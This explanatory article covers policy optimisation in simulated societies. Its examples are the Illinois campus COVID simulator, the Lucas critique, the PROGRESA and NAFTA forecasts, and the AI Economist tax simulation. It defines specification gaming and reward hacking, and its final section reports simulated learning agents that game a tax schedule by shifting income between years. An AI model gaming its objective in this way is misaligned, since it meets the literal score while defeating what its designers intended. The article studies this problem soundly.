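# Optimising Policies Against Simulated Societies: Simulator Fidelity, Specification Gaming and Goodhart Effects

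## What it means to optimise a policy in a simulated society

A policy is a rule that maps what a decision-maker observes to an action. Examples include tax schedules, lockdown rules, traffic-light timing plans and the trained behaviour of a customer-service agent. Optimising a policy in a simulated society means writing a program that imitates the people the policy will affect, scoring candidate rules in it, and adopting one that scores well. The program is always partly wrong about people, and a search for high scores tends to favour rules that score too high because of those errors.

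### The University of Illinois in autumn 2020

In the summer of 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign wanted to bring back about 35,000 undergraduates to campus. A team led by physicist Nigel Goldenfeld and civil engineer Ahmed Elbanna built a simulator of the campus to help decide whom to test, when and how often (University of Illinois News Bureau, *COVID-19 briefing*).

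*Mitigation of SARS-CoV-2 transmission at a large public university* (Ranoa, Holland and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulation in which 46,850 people each followed a schedule. Class hours came from the real timetable of autumn 2019. Nobody had comparable records of life outside class, so the team assumed plausible rules: two restaurant meals a day, 7,000 students in bars or at parties on Thursdays and weekends, and five of every fifty dormitory residents at a party in the building each night. An infected person gave off virus at a rate that depended on the activity, with 4 units an hour in a quiet classroom and 150 in a loud bar. Others in the room accumulated a dose, which set their chance of infection.

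The university had first planned to test everyone once a week. Ranoa and colleagues calculated how testing changes the reproduction number, the average number of people one infected person infects. Testing an infected person and isolating them immediately cuts short the time in which they can infect others. Averaged over the days on which the test might fall, weekly testing multiplies the reproduction number by 0.71, and testing every three and a half days multiplies it by 0.45. In the full simulator, the number was near 3 with no precautions and stayed above 1, the threshold for growth, with masks and distancing. Adding two tests a week lowered it to 0.35. According to the Deccan Herald, the university switched to two tests a week because of this modelling.

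Press reports give the team's forecast as either 500 or 700 cases because the team made two forecasts. IPM Newsroom's *U Of I Scientists Use COVID-19 Data To Make Predictions* reports that Goldenfeld's colleague Sergei Maslov said at a briefing on 6 August that the precautions should keep the autumn's cases under 500. Illinois Newsroom's *U Of I Officials* (2020) reports that on 21 August Goldenfeld expected about 500 infections during the semester and about 200 more students to arrive already infected, or about 700 in total. Both men described their assumptions about student socialising as a worst case. The local newsroom CU-CitizenAccess reported that the actual count reached 3,892 on the Friday when students left for Thanksgiving and passed 4,500 by 18 December.

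The forecast of how many students would arrive infected was roughly right. In *Entry screening and multi-layer mitigation of COVID-19 cases*, Elbanna, Wong and colleagues (2020) had put the number at 198, give or take 90, in their earliest estimate and at 270 in their most cautious one; testing between 12 and 23 August found 288 cases. Cases then rose when they should have fallen. Some students who knew they were infected kept going to parties, and some hosted them. "We didn't include that behavior in the model," Goldenfeld told reporters, as quoted by Knight (2020) in *College Professors Made Models Showing How Bad COVID-19 Would Be on Campus*.

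Accounts differ on how much disobedience the team had allowed for. The Deccan Herald reported that the modellers had assumed full compliance, but Goldenfeld wrote in an email that CU-CitizenAccess obtained that they had let a certain fraction of people ignore the rules. Ranoa and colleagues partly reconcile these accounts. Their main results assume that every student complies with testing, isolation and quarantine, and a second run with 60% compliance still gave a reproduction number of 0.5, well below 1. When the team re-ran the simulator in October to match the observed cases, they estimated compliance at roughly 50% to 70%. So 60% was about right as an average, yet the real reproduction number rose above 1 in four separate periods. Infections from outside the campus are part of the explanation. Another part is probably that the average doesn't show which students broke the rules, and an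 infected student who skips isolation to host forty people does far more harm than one who sits alone in the library.

A rival campus model predicted the total more closely but also failed to account for this behaviour. Eric Jakobsson and Santiago Núñez-Corrales had predicted at least 2,000 cases unless restrictions on indoor service in bars and restaurants came back, but Jakobsson admitted in September that "it never occurred to us" that significant numbers would refuse to isolate. The Daily Illini's *Professors highlight issues with University’s COVID-19 predictions* (2020) reports that Brent Roberts, who directed the university's Center for Social and Behavioral Science, had already published a warning on 16 August that more students would refuse to comply than anyone cared to admit.

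The university responded quickly. On 2 September, in *Increased undergraduate enforcement of COVID-19 safety guidelines*, Chancellor Jones confined undergraduates to essential activities for two weeks, said anyone who refused to isolate would be suspended immediately, and threatened to move the rest of the semester online. Staff tested undergraduates in the worst-hit buildings three times a week. The share of positive tests fell from 2.86% on 30 August to 0.25% on 12 September, though Ranoa and colleagues say they cannot tell which measure caused the fall. Classes stayed open all term, and nobody in the campus community died or went to hospital with the disease. For the spring, the university brought in social scientists and ran surveys and focus groups. Its president still expected only 300 to 500 cases in the opening weeks, but The Daily Illini's *UI’s spring case count continues to rise*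 (2021) reported 915 by mid-February.

The epidemiologist Rebecca Smith, who worked on the programme, defends such models in IPM Newsroom's *What The University Of Illinois Learned From Reopening Amid The Pandemic* as tools for comparing scenarios, not forecasting totals. The testing multipliers allow a rough check of that defence. Suppose only 60% of infected students isolate, and that they otherwise resemble those who don't. The multiplier for twice-weekly testing worsens from 0.45 to 1 − 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.67, and the one for weekly testing from 0.71 to 0.83. Testing twice a week still works better than testing once, so the simulator ranked the two options correctly, which was the question the administrators had asked.

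A simulator in which everyone isolates would have been a poorer guide to a different choice, such as whether to expand testing or close bars. It would overstate the value of testing relative to closing bars, because testing helps only by leading people to isolate and almost none of the benefit of closing bars depends on isolation.

### The terms, applied to the case

The simulator is the whole program, which covers the timetable, the rooms, the virus and the students. The behaviour model is the part that determines what each simulated person does. At Illinois, the damaging error was in the behaviour model's rule that students who test positive stay away from others.

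The score here is minus the number of cases. A policy's simulated value is its expected score in the simulator, here about −700. Its real value is its expected score in the world under the same objective. The difference is the sim-to-real gap, roughly 3,200 cases based on the Thanksgiving count. That figure is only an estimate, because the real value is an average over all the ways the autumn might have gone, and the university saw only one of them. It is also probably too small, because from 2 September the university ran a stricter policy than the one the team had simulated. On that day, the University of Illinois projected as many as 8,000 cases over the semester if the trend continued.

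Fidelity is how closely a simulator matches real behaviour in the respects that matter for the decision. The Illinois simulator included room volumes, ventilation rates and two sizes of respiratory droplet, but none of that detail helped predict what a twenty-year-old does after a positive test.

### Reinforcement learning and policy search

The Illinois team compared a few policies by hand. Reinforcement learning automates the comparison and extends it to far more candidates. The standard formulation appears in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook. A decision-maker, called the agent, interacts with an environment in discrete steps. The agent here is whoever or whatever sets the policy, although epidemiologists use the word for each simulated person. At each step the agent receives a description of the situation, called the state, and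 chooses an action. One step later it receives a number, called the reward, and a new state. On a campus, the state might be last week's positive tests by building, and the action might be a testing schedule and a limit on gatherings. The reward might start at zero and fall by one for each new infection and by some penalty for each restriction.

The agent's task is to maximise the expected value of the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones discounted:

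G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for 0.9⁹, or about 39%, of the same reward at the next step. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts, so an agent trained with it would never close the bars this week to prevent infections next month. In this notation, a policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and its value is the expected return from following it.

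Training starts with an arbitrary policy. The program runs it in the simulator for an episode (a semester, say), records the rewards, and adjusts the policy so that actions that led to high returns become more likely. It repeats this process, often many thousands of times. The mathematics assumes that the state contains everything about the past that affects the future. This may be nearly true for a robot arm, but it is not true for a student body, since last month's lockdown may have left resentment that does not show up in any test result.

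In policy search, the wider family of methods, the designer describes the policy by a few adjustable numbers, such as tests per week and the positivity rate that triggers restrictions, tries many settings in the simulator, and keeps the one with the highest average score. Elbanna and colleagues did this on a very small scale, running each bundle of measures ten times and comparing the results. A search over a million settings is very likely to turn up a peculiarity of the simulator that such a small search would probably miss.

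### Why anyone uses a simulator

The alternative to simulation is to test policies on people, which for most social policies is slow, expensive or indefensible. Goldenfeld's team estimated that without rapid testing and isolation the virus would reach 20,000 students in about a month, so no one could have withheld those measures as an experiment. Even a harmless trial would have produced results in December, but the university needed them by August. Elbanna and colleagues could also simulate the autumn of 2020 ten times from the same starting point, while a real campus cannot go back to move-in day and try weekly testing instead.

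Under the same pressures, people want a simulator most when they have the least data to build one. *High-Resolution Agent-Based Modeling of Campus Population Behaviors for Pandemic Response Planning* (2024) recounts how Binghamton University, under orders from New York State to reopen safely, turned to a detailed behavioural simulation when little was known about the virus or about how people on campus would behave. "If data doesn't exist, we don't like to make up numbers," Smith told The Daily Illini. That reluctance is understandable, but leaving a behaviour out amounts to setting it to zero, which is also a made-up number.

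### Three failures that look alike

A policy can score well in simulation and disappoint in the world for three reasons, and people often run them together.

- The simulator predicts people wrongly: every simulated student with a positive test stays at home.
- The objective omits something that matters: a score that counts only infections gives full marks to a policy that locks students in their rooms all term.
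- The optimiser selects policies that profit from either fault: a search over thousands of schedules drops every limit on bars and buys more tests, because simulated students always isolate.

Simulator error and an incomplete objective need different remedies. Better data on isolation would have corrected the Illinois forecast, but only a fuller objective would have accounted for a student's loneliness. Selection needs separate treatment because it concentrates existing errors rather than creating new ones, and this effect grows as the search compares more candidates. Simulator exploitation occurs when the selected policy scores well by relying on behaviour that occurs in the simulator but not in the world. A perfect simulator would eliminate it, but the selected policy would still lock students in their rooms because the objective omits their loneliness.

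A faulty objective is usually a proxy objective, a measurable score that designers optimise in place of what they want. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure which tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone optimises it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities in British monetary policy tended to break down when the authorities relied on them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its popular wording, that a measure which becomes a target is no longer a good measure. The campus positivity rate shows how this could happen. The rate follows the epidemic while the pattern of testing stays fixed, but an administrator under orders to lower it could test more people who are unlikely to be infected. Nobody at Illinois is known to have done so, but the volume of campus tests pulled the regional rate down so far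 that the state began to leave them out of its calculation.

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, is behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. This now common definition comes from *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), which gives the example of a student who copies someone else's homework to get the mark. Reinforcement learning researchers have long worried about the problem. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take them and lose the game. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built small test environments for several problems, including what they called reward gaming, and scored each agent on a second performance measure that they hid from it. Some writers also use the term for the exploitation of simulator errors.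 The distinction is useful because specification gaming is fixed by rewriting the objective, while the exploitation of simulator errors is fixed by correcting the simulator.

### The order of the work

Policy designers who use a simulated society must first ask how people will respond when the policy changes, since habits measured under the old rules may not survive the new ones (economists call this the Lucas critique). They then build the simulated population and check whether the simulator can rank policies, which is a separate test from whether it can forecast totals. Next, they estimate how optimisation will affect the remaining errors, set the objective, and search for a policy that holds up across several simulators that disagree. They then test the policy in a trial on real people. After adoption, they monitor the policy and recalibrate the simulator, because people keep changing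 after its last update.

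## Why people may respond differently once the policy changes

Modellers usually fit a behaviour model to records of what people did under the policy of the time. If those people acted partly on what they expected from that policy, a new policy can change the behaviour the modellers measured. The economist Robert Lucas gave the classic account of this problem, known as the Lucas critique, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976).

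### Lucas's argument

Lucas was writing about the large statistical models of a national economy that economists then used to compare tax and monetary policies. He reduced them to one equation:

y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, θ, ε_t)

Here y is the state of the economy (output, prices, employment), x is what the government sets, and ε is a random shock. The symbol θ stands for numbers economists estimate from past data, such as the share of an extra dollar households spend. To evaluate a policy, an economist feeds a planned series of x into the equation, runs it forward and scores the result.

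The comparison is valid only if θ stays the same under every policy the economist tests, and Lucas gave a reason to expect it to change. θ summarises the decisions of households and firms. A firm deciding whether to buy a machine must predict future prices and taxes, and its predictions depend on how it thinks the government behaves. When the government adopts a different rule, the firm's predictions change, so its best decision changes, and so does θ. Lucas therefore replaced the fixed θ with θ(λ), where λ describes the government's rule. Even an economist who had estimated the old θ perfectly would forecast the wrong response to a new rule, and more data from the old one would not help.

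A model can forecast well and still fail to predict the effects of a new policy. Lucas agreed that the models forecast the next few quarters well, but he pointed out that their users achieved this by shifting an equation's constant term when its errors ran in one direction for a while. These adjustments track θ as it drifts, but they don't show how θ would change under an untried policy.

### A worked example with inflation

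Suppose output rises by 0.5 points for each point by which inflation exceeds what people expect:

output gain = 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

For decades people have expected 2% inflation, while the actual rate has varied between 0% and 4%. An analyst with no data on expectations plots output against inflation and finds that the line output gain = 0.5 × inflation − 1 fits the past perfectly. According to this line, 6% inflation would bring 0.5 × 6 − 1 = 2 points of extra output every year, indefinitely, so an optimiser chooses 6%.

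In the first year people still expect 2% inflation, so output rises by 2 points. If their expectations then close half the gap with actual inflation each year, the gain falls to 1 point, then 0.5, then 0.25. Once they expect 6%, the gain is 0.5 × (6 − 6) = 0, but inflation is still 6%. Returning to 2% now lowers output by 2 points until expectations come down again. Lucas thought the real models had failed in this way, roughly forecasting the start of the inflation then under way but not the worse trade-off that followed.

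The slope of 0.5 can change too. In Lucas's version, a seller who sees the price of her own good rise can't tell whether customers want more of it or all prices are going up. She produces more only to the extent that she attributes the rise to demand for her own good. The share she attributes to demand is τ²/(σ² + τ²), where τ² is the variance of prices between markets and σ² is the variance of the general price level around its expected value. When the two variances are equal, this share is 0.5. If an erratic policy then triples σ², the share drops to 0.25, and surprise inflation raises output by half as much as before.

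By the end of the example, people have rational expectations, a term from the economist John Muth. Their expectations match, on average, what the process produces, so they still make errors but do not keep making the same one. Lucas claimed that outsiders can predict how people will respond to a policy only when the outsiders and those people understand it the same way. He did not claim that people grasp a new policy at once.

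People's response to a policy can differ severalfold depending only on how long they expect it to last. Lucas showed this with the investment tax credit, which refunds part of the price of new equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated its effect by assuming that firms treated every change as permanent. At the rates Lucas used, a machine loses 15% of its value a year and a firm pays 14% a year for capital. Holding a $100 machine for a year therefore costs the firm $114 minus the $85 the machine is worth at the end, or $29. A permanent 10% credit lowers both the purchase price and the resale value by a tenth, so the cost falls by $2.90.

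Suppose firms know that the credit is usually off for about five years and then on for one. While it is on, a firm pays $90 for a machine that will be worth the full $85 a year later, and the cost is $17.60. While it is off, a one-in-five chance that the credit will return next year and lower the value of used machines raises the cost to $30.70. Switching the credit on therefore lowers the cost by $13.10, and in Lucas's model investment rises 4.5 times as much as the standard method would forecast. He thought the ratio would be somewhat smaller if firms took longer than a year to adjust.

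### When people anticipate the planner

Adding people's expectations to the simulator and optimising again may not fix the problem. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). Optimal control, the branch of mathematics on which reinforcement learning draws, picks the best action at each step given the current state. It assumes what happens next depends on the present state and on actions taken so far. They argued that when people look ahead, what they do today also depends on what they expect the planner to do later.

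"Rules Rather than Discretion" gives the example of a flood plain. Society would be better off if nobody built there, but once houses are standing, dams to protect them are worth the money. A government that takes the best action at each step will build the dams, and people foresee this and build the houses. If the government could not build dams, people would not build houses there and no dams would be needed. The government that can build dams has the right objective and knows exactly how people will respond, but it still does worse because it remains free to choose again later.

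The same thing happens with inflation. Suppose the planner's score is the output gain minus a penalty, where the penalty is the inflation rate squared and then divided by 24. Dividing by 24 makes 6% the best choice in the worked example.

| Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Output gain | Cost of inflation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 0 | 0.17 | −0.17 |
| 2% | 6% | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
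| 6% | 6% | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 6% | 0% | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0% | 6% | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Whatever inflation people expect, the planner gets the highest score at that moment by setting it at 6%. People work this out, expect 6%, and the score settles at −1.5. A planner forced to keep inflation at zero would score 0. Promising zero would not achieve this, because if people believed the promise, the planner could score 1.5 by breaking it.

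Kydland and Prescott concluded that governments should use economic theory to compare whole rules, adopt one that performs well, and make it hard to change. They preferred simple rules because the public can see when an official breaks them, and suggested that Congress could legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years. In a simulator, comparing rules this way means scoring each one after the simulated people have adapted to it, as in the AI Economist, a tax simulation covered in the next section. The score applies only if the government keeps to the rule.

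Recalibrating the simulator after each policy change does not reliably solve the problem. Kydland and Prescott simulated a government that used the investment tax credit to steer an industry's output and investment towards targets. The government estimated how firms had invested under an unchanging credit, computed the best policy, waited for firms to adjust, then estimated and optimised again. In one run, the first two rounds improved results, but performance deteriorated after the third, and the process settled on a policy clearly worse than leaving the credit alone. The difference was roughly equivalent to missing the targets by 10% on average. In another run, the process never settled, and the swings grew with every round. Most runs converged, but in each of those Kydland and Prescott found a simple rule that did better. Machine-learning researchers now study a similar loop under the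 name performative prediction.

### Estimating what should survive the change

Many economists responded to Lucas with structural estimation. They estimate people's preferences, such as how much a family values schooling relative to income, and their constraints, such as wages and distances. They then calculate what people with those preferences would do under the new policy. Economists often call these quantities "deep" parameters because they assume policy does not alter them.

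Forecasting how people will respond to a new policy sometimes requires little theory. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Todd and Wolpin, 2023) explains the method with a welfare benefit, and it works equally well for a school subsidy. Suppose a family has an income of 1,000 pesos and a child who could earn 300. If the government pays 200 for attending school, the family will have 1,200 with the child at school and 1,300 with the child at work. A family with an income of 1,200 whose child could earn only 100 already faces that choice without a subsidy. An economist can observe such families to forecast the effect of a subsidy that nobody has yet received. The method assumes that a peso of subsidy has the same effect as a peso of wages forgone.

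### A school subsidy in Mexico

Mexico's PROGRESA programme allowed a demanding test of whether a model can predict how people will respond to a new policy. From 1998 the programme paid poor rural families whose children attended school regularly, and total benefits averaged about a quarter of family income. The government had randomly assigned 320 villages to start that year and 186 to serve as controls. Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin built a model in which a couple decides each year whether to have another child and whether each existing child will study, stay at home or, from the age of 12, work for pay. They estimated the model using data on families who had not received the subsidy, then used it to predict what the subsidised families would do.

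In *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, Todd and Wolpin (2002) predicted that 74.9% of girls and 77.1% of boys aged 12 to 15 in the subsidised group would attend school. The actual figures were 74.4% and 76.3%. These predictions were impressively close, but a policymaker needs to know how much the subsidy changed attendance. A model can predict attendance with the subsidy accurately and still get the change wrong if its estimate of attendance without the subsidy is wrong. This model's estimates of that baseline tended to be a few percentage points too low.

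The model predicted the subsidy's effect on attendance well for girls. One prediction was a rise of 10.1 percentage points, and the experimental estimates ranged from 7.9 to 10.3. The model predicted an effect of similar size for boys, but the experiment found a smaller one that was usually not statistically distinguishable from zero. Among children who had finished sixth grade but were behind for their age, the model overpredicted attendance under the subsidy by 7.2 percentage points for girls and 8.4 for boys, though these groups were small.

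In *Education Choices in Mexico* (2001, revised 2010), Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago tested the assumption that a peso of grant works like a peso of lost wages. They estimated a simpler model of boys' schooling that let the two effects differ. They found that the grant affected the value of attending school about four times as much as an equal change in wages, and they firmly rejected the hypothesis that the two effects were equal. A family may value extra money more when its child is at school than when the child is earning.

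The assumption of equal effects changed the forecasts considerably. In the experiment, the grant raised boys' enrolment by about 5 percentage points. When Attanasio and his colleagues used only the control villages and made this assumption, their model predicted 3.1. When they used all the villages and dropped the assumption, it predicted 4.7, but this was a weaker test because the model had already used the experiment's results. Todd and Wolpin also assumed equal effects, but they overpredicted the effect on boys. They studied only landless families, whose boys responded less to the grant.

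Researchers can use a structural model to evaluate designs that no experiment has tried. Nearly all Mexican children attended the early grades even without the grant, so Todd and Wolpin simulated dropping it in grades three to five and raising it by about 45% in grades six to nine. The model predicted that, at roughly the same cost, this change would raise the share of children finishing ninth grade by 3.4 percentage points for girls and 3.8 for boys. The experiment supports this forecast only in part, because no family in it received the larger grants.

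Some behaviour is impossible to estimate before a policy exists. As Todd and Wolpin point out, data on people without a welfare programme cannot show how many would refuse its benefits out of shame. Similarly, the University of Illinois could not have used records of student life in 2019 to estimate how many students would isolate after a positive test in 2020.

### Trade forecasts for NAFTA

Models of whole economies have a poorer record. Before the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) between the United States, Canada and Mexico came into force in 1994, economists forecast its effects with applied general equilibrium models. These represent consumers' tastes, firms' technologies and the links between industries, and calculate the prices at which all markets balance. *An Evaluation of the Performance of Applied General Equilibrium Models* (Kehoe, 2003) compared the forecasts of three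 of the most prominent models with what happened. The models drastically underestimated the agreement's effect on trade within North America and missed much of the difference between industries. *Predicting the effects of NAFTA with the BDS, GTAP, and EK models* (Fox, Shikher and Tsigas, 2015), which also reviews later work, reports that predictions made from pre-NAFTA data had little correlation with the actual changes in trade. Such forecasts would have been of little use to a government deciding which industries would need help.

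Kehoe traced much of the error to products that the three countries had barely traded before. Models of this kind typically scale existing trade flows up or down, so they predict almost no trade in such products after an agreement. The models also missed changes in productivity. By this account, the errors came from what the modellers wrongly held fixed, not from mistaken expectations, so adding rational expectations to the models would not have corrected them.

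The comparison is less clean than the Mexican one, because no randomly chosen group of countries stayed outside the agreement and the peso collapsed within a year of the agreement taking effect. In a talk reported by the Dallas Fed, Kehoe used Spain's entry into the European Union to show that such models can also do a good job.

### How much the critique matters in practice

Lucas thought his argument only occasionally mattered for short-term forecasts. Many Keynesian economists doubted that it explained the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s. They looked for shifts in behaviour when policy changed and generally concluded that other factors were the main causes.

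Modelling people's reasons can improve a forecast, but does not always do so. A few studies have compared structural models, which include those reasons, with statistical ones on the same task, and Todd and Wolpin describe two. In 1982 a firm offered a bonus to workers over 55 who retired. Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise fitted several models to data from before the offer, and found that a structural model, in which workers plan ahead, predicted the effect better than a purely statistical one. When Keane and Wolpin forecast the later occupations of a group of young American men, the structural model did better for white-collar work and the statistical one for blue-collar work.

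Estimates of supposedly deep parameters can also shift with the data. When Attanasio and colleagues used only the control villages, they estimated the weight that families put on a child's wage at 0.357. Adding the subsidised villages lowered it to 0.103. The best-fitting discount factor, which measures how much families value next year relative to this one, fell from 0.975 to 0.89. The government had assigned the villages at random, so their families should have had the same preferences on average. The most likely explanation is that the model left out something that then affected the estimates.

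A logical difficulty remains even if preferences are stable. Todd and Wolpin note that dynamic models generally treat a policy change as a surprise. But people who have seen one government replace its rule may expect the next to do the same. Grossman's *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* discusses a proof by Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon that Lucas's method of evaluating policies is open to the logic of his critique.

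How much people's behaviour changes with the policy probably depends on how far ahead they need to look. A driver stopping at a red light doesn't need to think about next year's signal timings, so a traffic engineer can estimate braking behaviour from old data with some confidence. A family deciding whether to move closer to a road does need to consider how busy the road will be in future. Decisions about investment, schooling and retirement are more like the family's than the driver's.

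### Questions to ask of a simulator

The following questions apply to any behaviour model. The answers here are for the Illinois campus simulator.

- Which parts of people's behaviour does the simulator hold fixed when the policy changes? It fixed students' social habits and their compliance with isolation.
- Under which past policies did anyone observe that behaviour? The class timetable dated from before any restrictions, and the rules for social life and isolation were assumptions.
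- Does the candidate policy lie outside that range? Testing everyone twice a week and ordering the infected to isolate lay entirely outside it.

A policy outside the range of past experience may still be a good one, but its simulated value then depends on the modeller's theory of behaviour, which needs its own evidence. Comparing a policy's size with past values is not enough to show whether it falls within that range. A 10% tax credit can be within the historical range of rates and still be new to firms if it is the first they know to be temporary. In the inflation example, the data ran from 0% to 4%, so 6% was an extrapolation. Holding inflation at 4% for ten years would also have been one, because inflation had never stayed at that level in the data.

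## Building the simulated population

Modellers who expect behaviour to change with the policy need a program that produces the change. They have four main ways to build one: hand-written rules, simulated people who learn to pursue a stated goal, models trained to copy recorded behaviour, and language models that play each person. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SOCIOVERSE2*, a general framework for social simulation, give the common form:

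B = f(P, E)

The behaviour model f takes a population P and its environment E, which includes the policy, and produces behaviour B. Behaviour at one step changes the environment at the next. For example, crowded bars today lead to more infections tomorrow. To compare two policies, a modeller changes E and keeps P and f fixed, so the comparison depends on how f responds to E.

### Hand-written rules

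In the Illinois campus simulator, each simulated student followed hand-written rules such as "attend this class at ten" and, in one run, "comply with isolation with probability 0.6". At every step, this kind of program looks up a person's situation, draws a random number if the rule involves chance, and carries out the result.

Rules need less data than the alternatives because a modeller can fill any gap with a guess. Readers can find the guess, dispute it and rerun the simulator with another number, which is much harder with a neural network. Rules can also include habits and mistakes that a theory of rational choice leaves out. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) acknowledge this advantage in *The AI Economist*, although their own tax simulator works differently. They cite a model of tax collection based on experimental data from Chile and Italy.

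The usual error is to keep a behavioural rule fixed when the policy changes. Suppose a university has measured 60% compliance with a ten-day isolation order and wants to choose the best isolation length. The figures below are invented.

| Length of isolation | Spread prevented if a student complies | Simulated result at 60% compliance | Real compliance | Real result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 70% | 42% | 80% | 56% |
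| 10 days | 95% | 57% | 60% | 57% |
| 20 days | 100% | 60% | 30% | 30% |

The simulator exactly predicts the result of the policy that produced its data. But an optimiser using it chooses twenty days of isolation, which the simulator predicts will prevent 60% of the spread, and this gives the worst result of the three options. A modeller could make compliance fall as isolation gets longer, but would first have to think of this effect and find some evidence of how steeply compliance falls. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh, 2026) calls this need to anticipate every relevant factor a knowledge bottleneck.

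### Simulated people who pursue a goal

A modeller can instead specify what people want and use reinforcement learning to work out what they do. The best-known example in policy design is the AI Economist, which Zheng and colleagues built to search for good income taxes. Its taxpayers and government are both learning agents.

Its main world, Gather-Trade-Build, is a grid of 25 by 25 squares with four workers, or 40 by 40 with ten. Wood and stone appear on certain squares, and workers collect them by moving there. A worker can use one unit of each to build a house, which earns 10 to 30 coins depending on the worker's skill. Workers can also trade wood and stone at prices of up to 10 coins. A run lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years.

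Each worker tries to maximise a utility that rises with coins and falls with effort:

utility = (C^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − L

C is the worker's coins after tax, and L is all the labour the worker has done so far. Moving, gathering, trading and building each add to L. η sets how quickly extra coins lose their value. At η = 0.5, chosen here for easy arithmetic, going from 100 to 121 coins adds 2 units of utility, while going from 400 to 421 adds only about 1. A rich worker will therefore turn down a job that a poor one would take. Workers also take future rewards into account. At the discount rate that Zheng and colleagues used, a reward five tax years away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

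The government, or planner, sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets at the start of every year. Each rate can be any multiple of 5% from 0% to 100%, which gives about 1.8 billion possible schedules. The simulator then shares the revenue equally among the workers. The planner has data on prices, incomes and belongings, but not on skill, so it cannot tax skill directly.

Zheng and colleagues gave the planner two alternative objectives. One was a weighted average of the workers' utilities, with more weight on those with less money. The other was equality multiplied by productivity, where productivity is total income and equality runs from 0, when one worker has everything, to 1, when all have the same. Suppose four workers end with 10, 20, 30 and 40 coins. Equality is 0.67 and the total is 100, so the score is 67. If a tax leaves them with 20, 20, 25 and 25, the total falls to 90 but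 equality rises to 0.93, giving a score of 83, so a planner with this objective would choose the tax.

### Training the workers and the planner together

The training has two levels. The workers learn to maximise utility under the current taxes, and the planner learns to choose taxes that lead the workers to produce a high social score. Both learn during the same runs. Ideally the workers would adapt fully to each tax schedule before the planner learned from it, but with so many schedules that would take far too long. After each batch of play, the program adjusts the workers' neural network towards actions that raised their utility, and the planner's network towards taxes that raised the social score.

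This makes learning unstable. When the planner changes a tax rate, it changes the reward for work, and habits the workers have just learned may no longer be worthwhile. Meanwhile, the planner is judging its taxes by the behaviour of workers who haven't yet adapted to them. Early training is also difficult because most actions take effort and few earn money. A worker who acts at random under a randomly chosen 90% tax will probably end up worse off and may settle on doing nothing, which would leave the planner optimising taxes for an economy in which nobody works.

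Zheng and colleagues steadied the process with a curriculum, which starts with an easy problem and makes it harder by degrees. It had three parts:

- For the first 50 million steps there were no taxes, and the cost of labour rose gradually, so workers could discover that building houses pays.
- When taxes began, the highest permitted rate also rose gradually.
- The planner at first had to set its rates largely at random, so workers learned how to respond to many different schedules. Only as this requirement eased could it start to favour taxes that scored well.

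The second phase lasted another billion steps. The planner's score still swung widely early on, and it did not improve at all if Zheng and colleagues let the planner start optimising too soon. These training problems matter as much as the final score when judging such a system, because a badly trained population can look like one with odd preferences, and a planner can exploit the workers' unfinished learning as easily as any other error.

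### Results against the Saez formula

The main comparison was with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which gives the best marginal tax rate at each income:

τ = (1 − G)/(1 − G + a × e)

G is the value the planner puts on an extra coin for people above that income, relative to its value for the average person. The number a is larger when people above that level become rare quickly as income rises. The elasticity e is the percentage by which income rises when people keep 1% more of each extra coin. With G = 0.5 and a = 2, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a tax rate of 22%, and an elasticity of 3 gives 8%.

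Zheng and colleagues first tried a simple economy in which 100 workers each chose their hours once, as the formula assumes. The AI Economist found almost the same taxes as the formula. This is a useful check on the training method because the right answer was known in advance.

In Gather-Trade-Build, the AI Economist did better than the formula. With four workers, it raised the weighted average of utilities by more than 8% and the product of equality and productivity by more than 12%. With ten workers, the gains were 2% and 8.6%. Zheng and colleagues gave the formula an advantage by trying many elasticities and using the one at which it scored best. That elasticity was about 3 in the four-worker world, whereas ordinary regression on the simulated data gave an estimate of about 0.87.

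The two elasticities differ largely because the workers trade. When the tax on high incomes goes up, the most skilled builder buys less wood and stone, so their prices fall. The poor workers who gather these materials then earn less, even though they pay none of the higher tax. Saez's formula misses this loss because it assumes that each person responds independently. Interactions like this are a good reason to simulate an economy.

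In the four-worker world, it found a strange tax schedule, with marginal rates highest on income between 39 and 160 coins and low on either side. In another layout, where water divides the map and only one half has wood, the best schedule depended on which workers started in the richer half. Zheng and colleagues regard this as evidence that the method adapts well. It is also a reason for caution, because a real finance ministry does not know its economy in such detail and would get a different schedule from each plausible guess.

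### The workers learn to game the tax

High earners in the simulation learned to move income between years to lower their tax bills, although nobody had programmed them to do this. A simplified version of the schedule shows how this saves tax. Suppose the rate is 10% up to 40 coins, 60% from 40 to 160, and 10% above that. A worker who earns 160 coins in each of two years pays 76 a year, or 152 in total. A worker who earns 40 in the first year and 280 in the second has the same total income but pays 4 and then 88, or 92 in total. The behaviour did not appear under a schedule based on US federal taxes, where rates rise with income and uneven earnings raise the bill.

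The AI Economist lost revenue to this gaming but still collected more than the other tax systems, and its scores include the loss. An analyst who had fixed the workers' behaviour in advance would have overestimated the revenue. However, the workers could only shift income, not hide it, because the simulator reported every coin to the planner.

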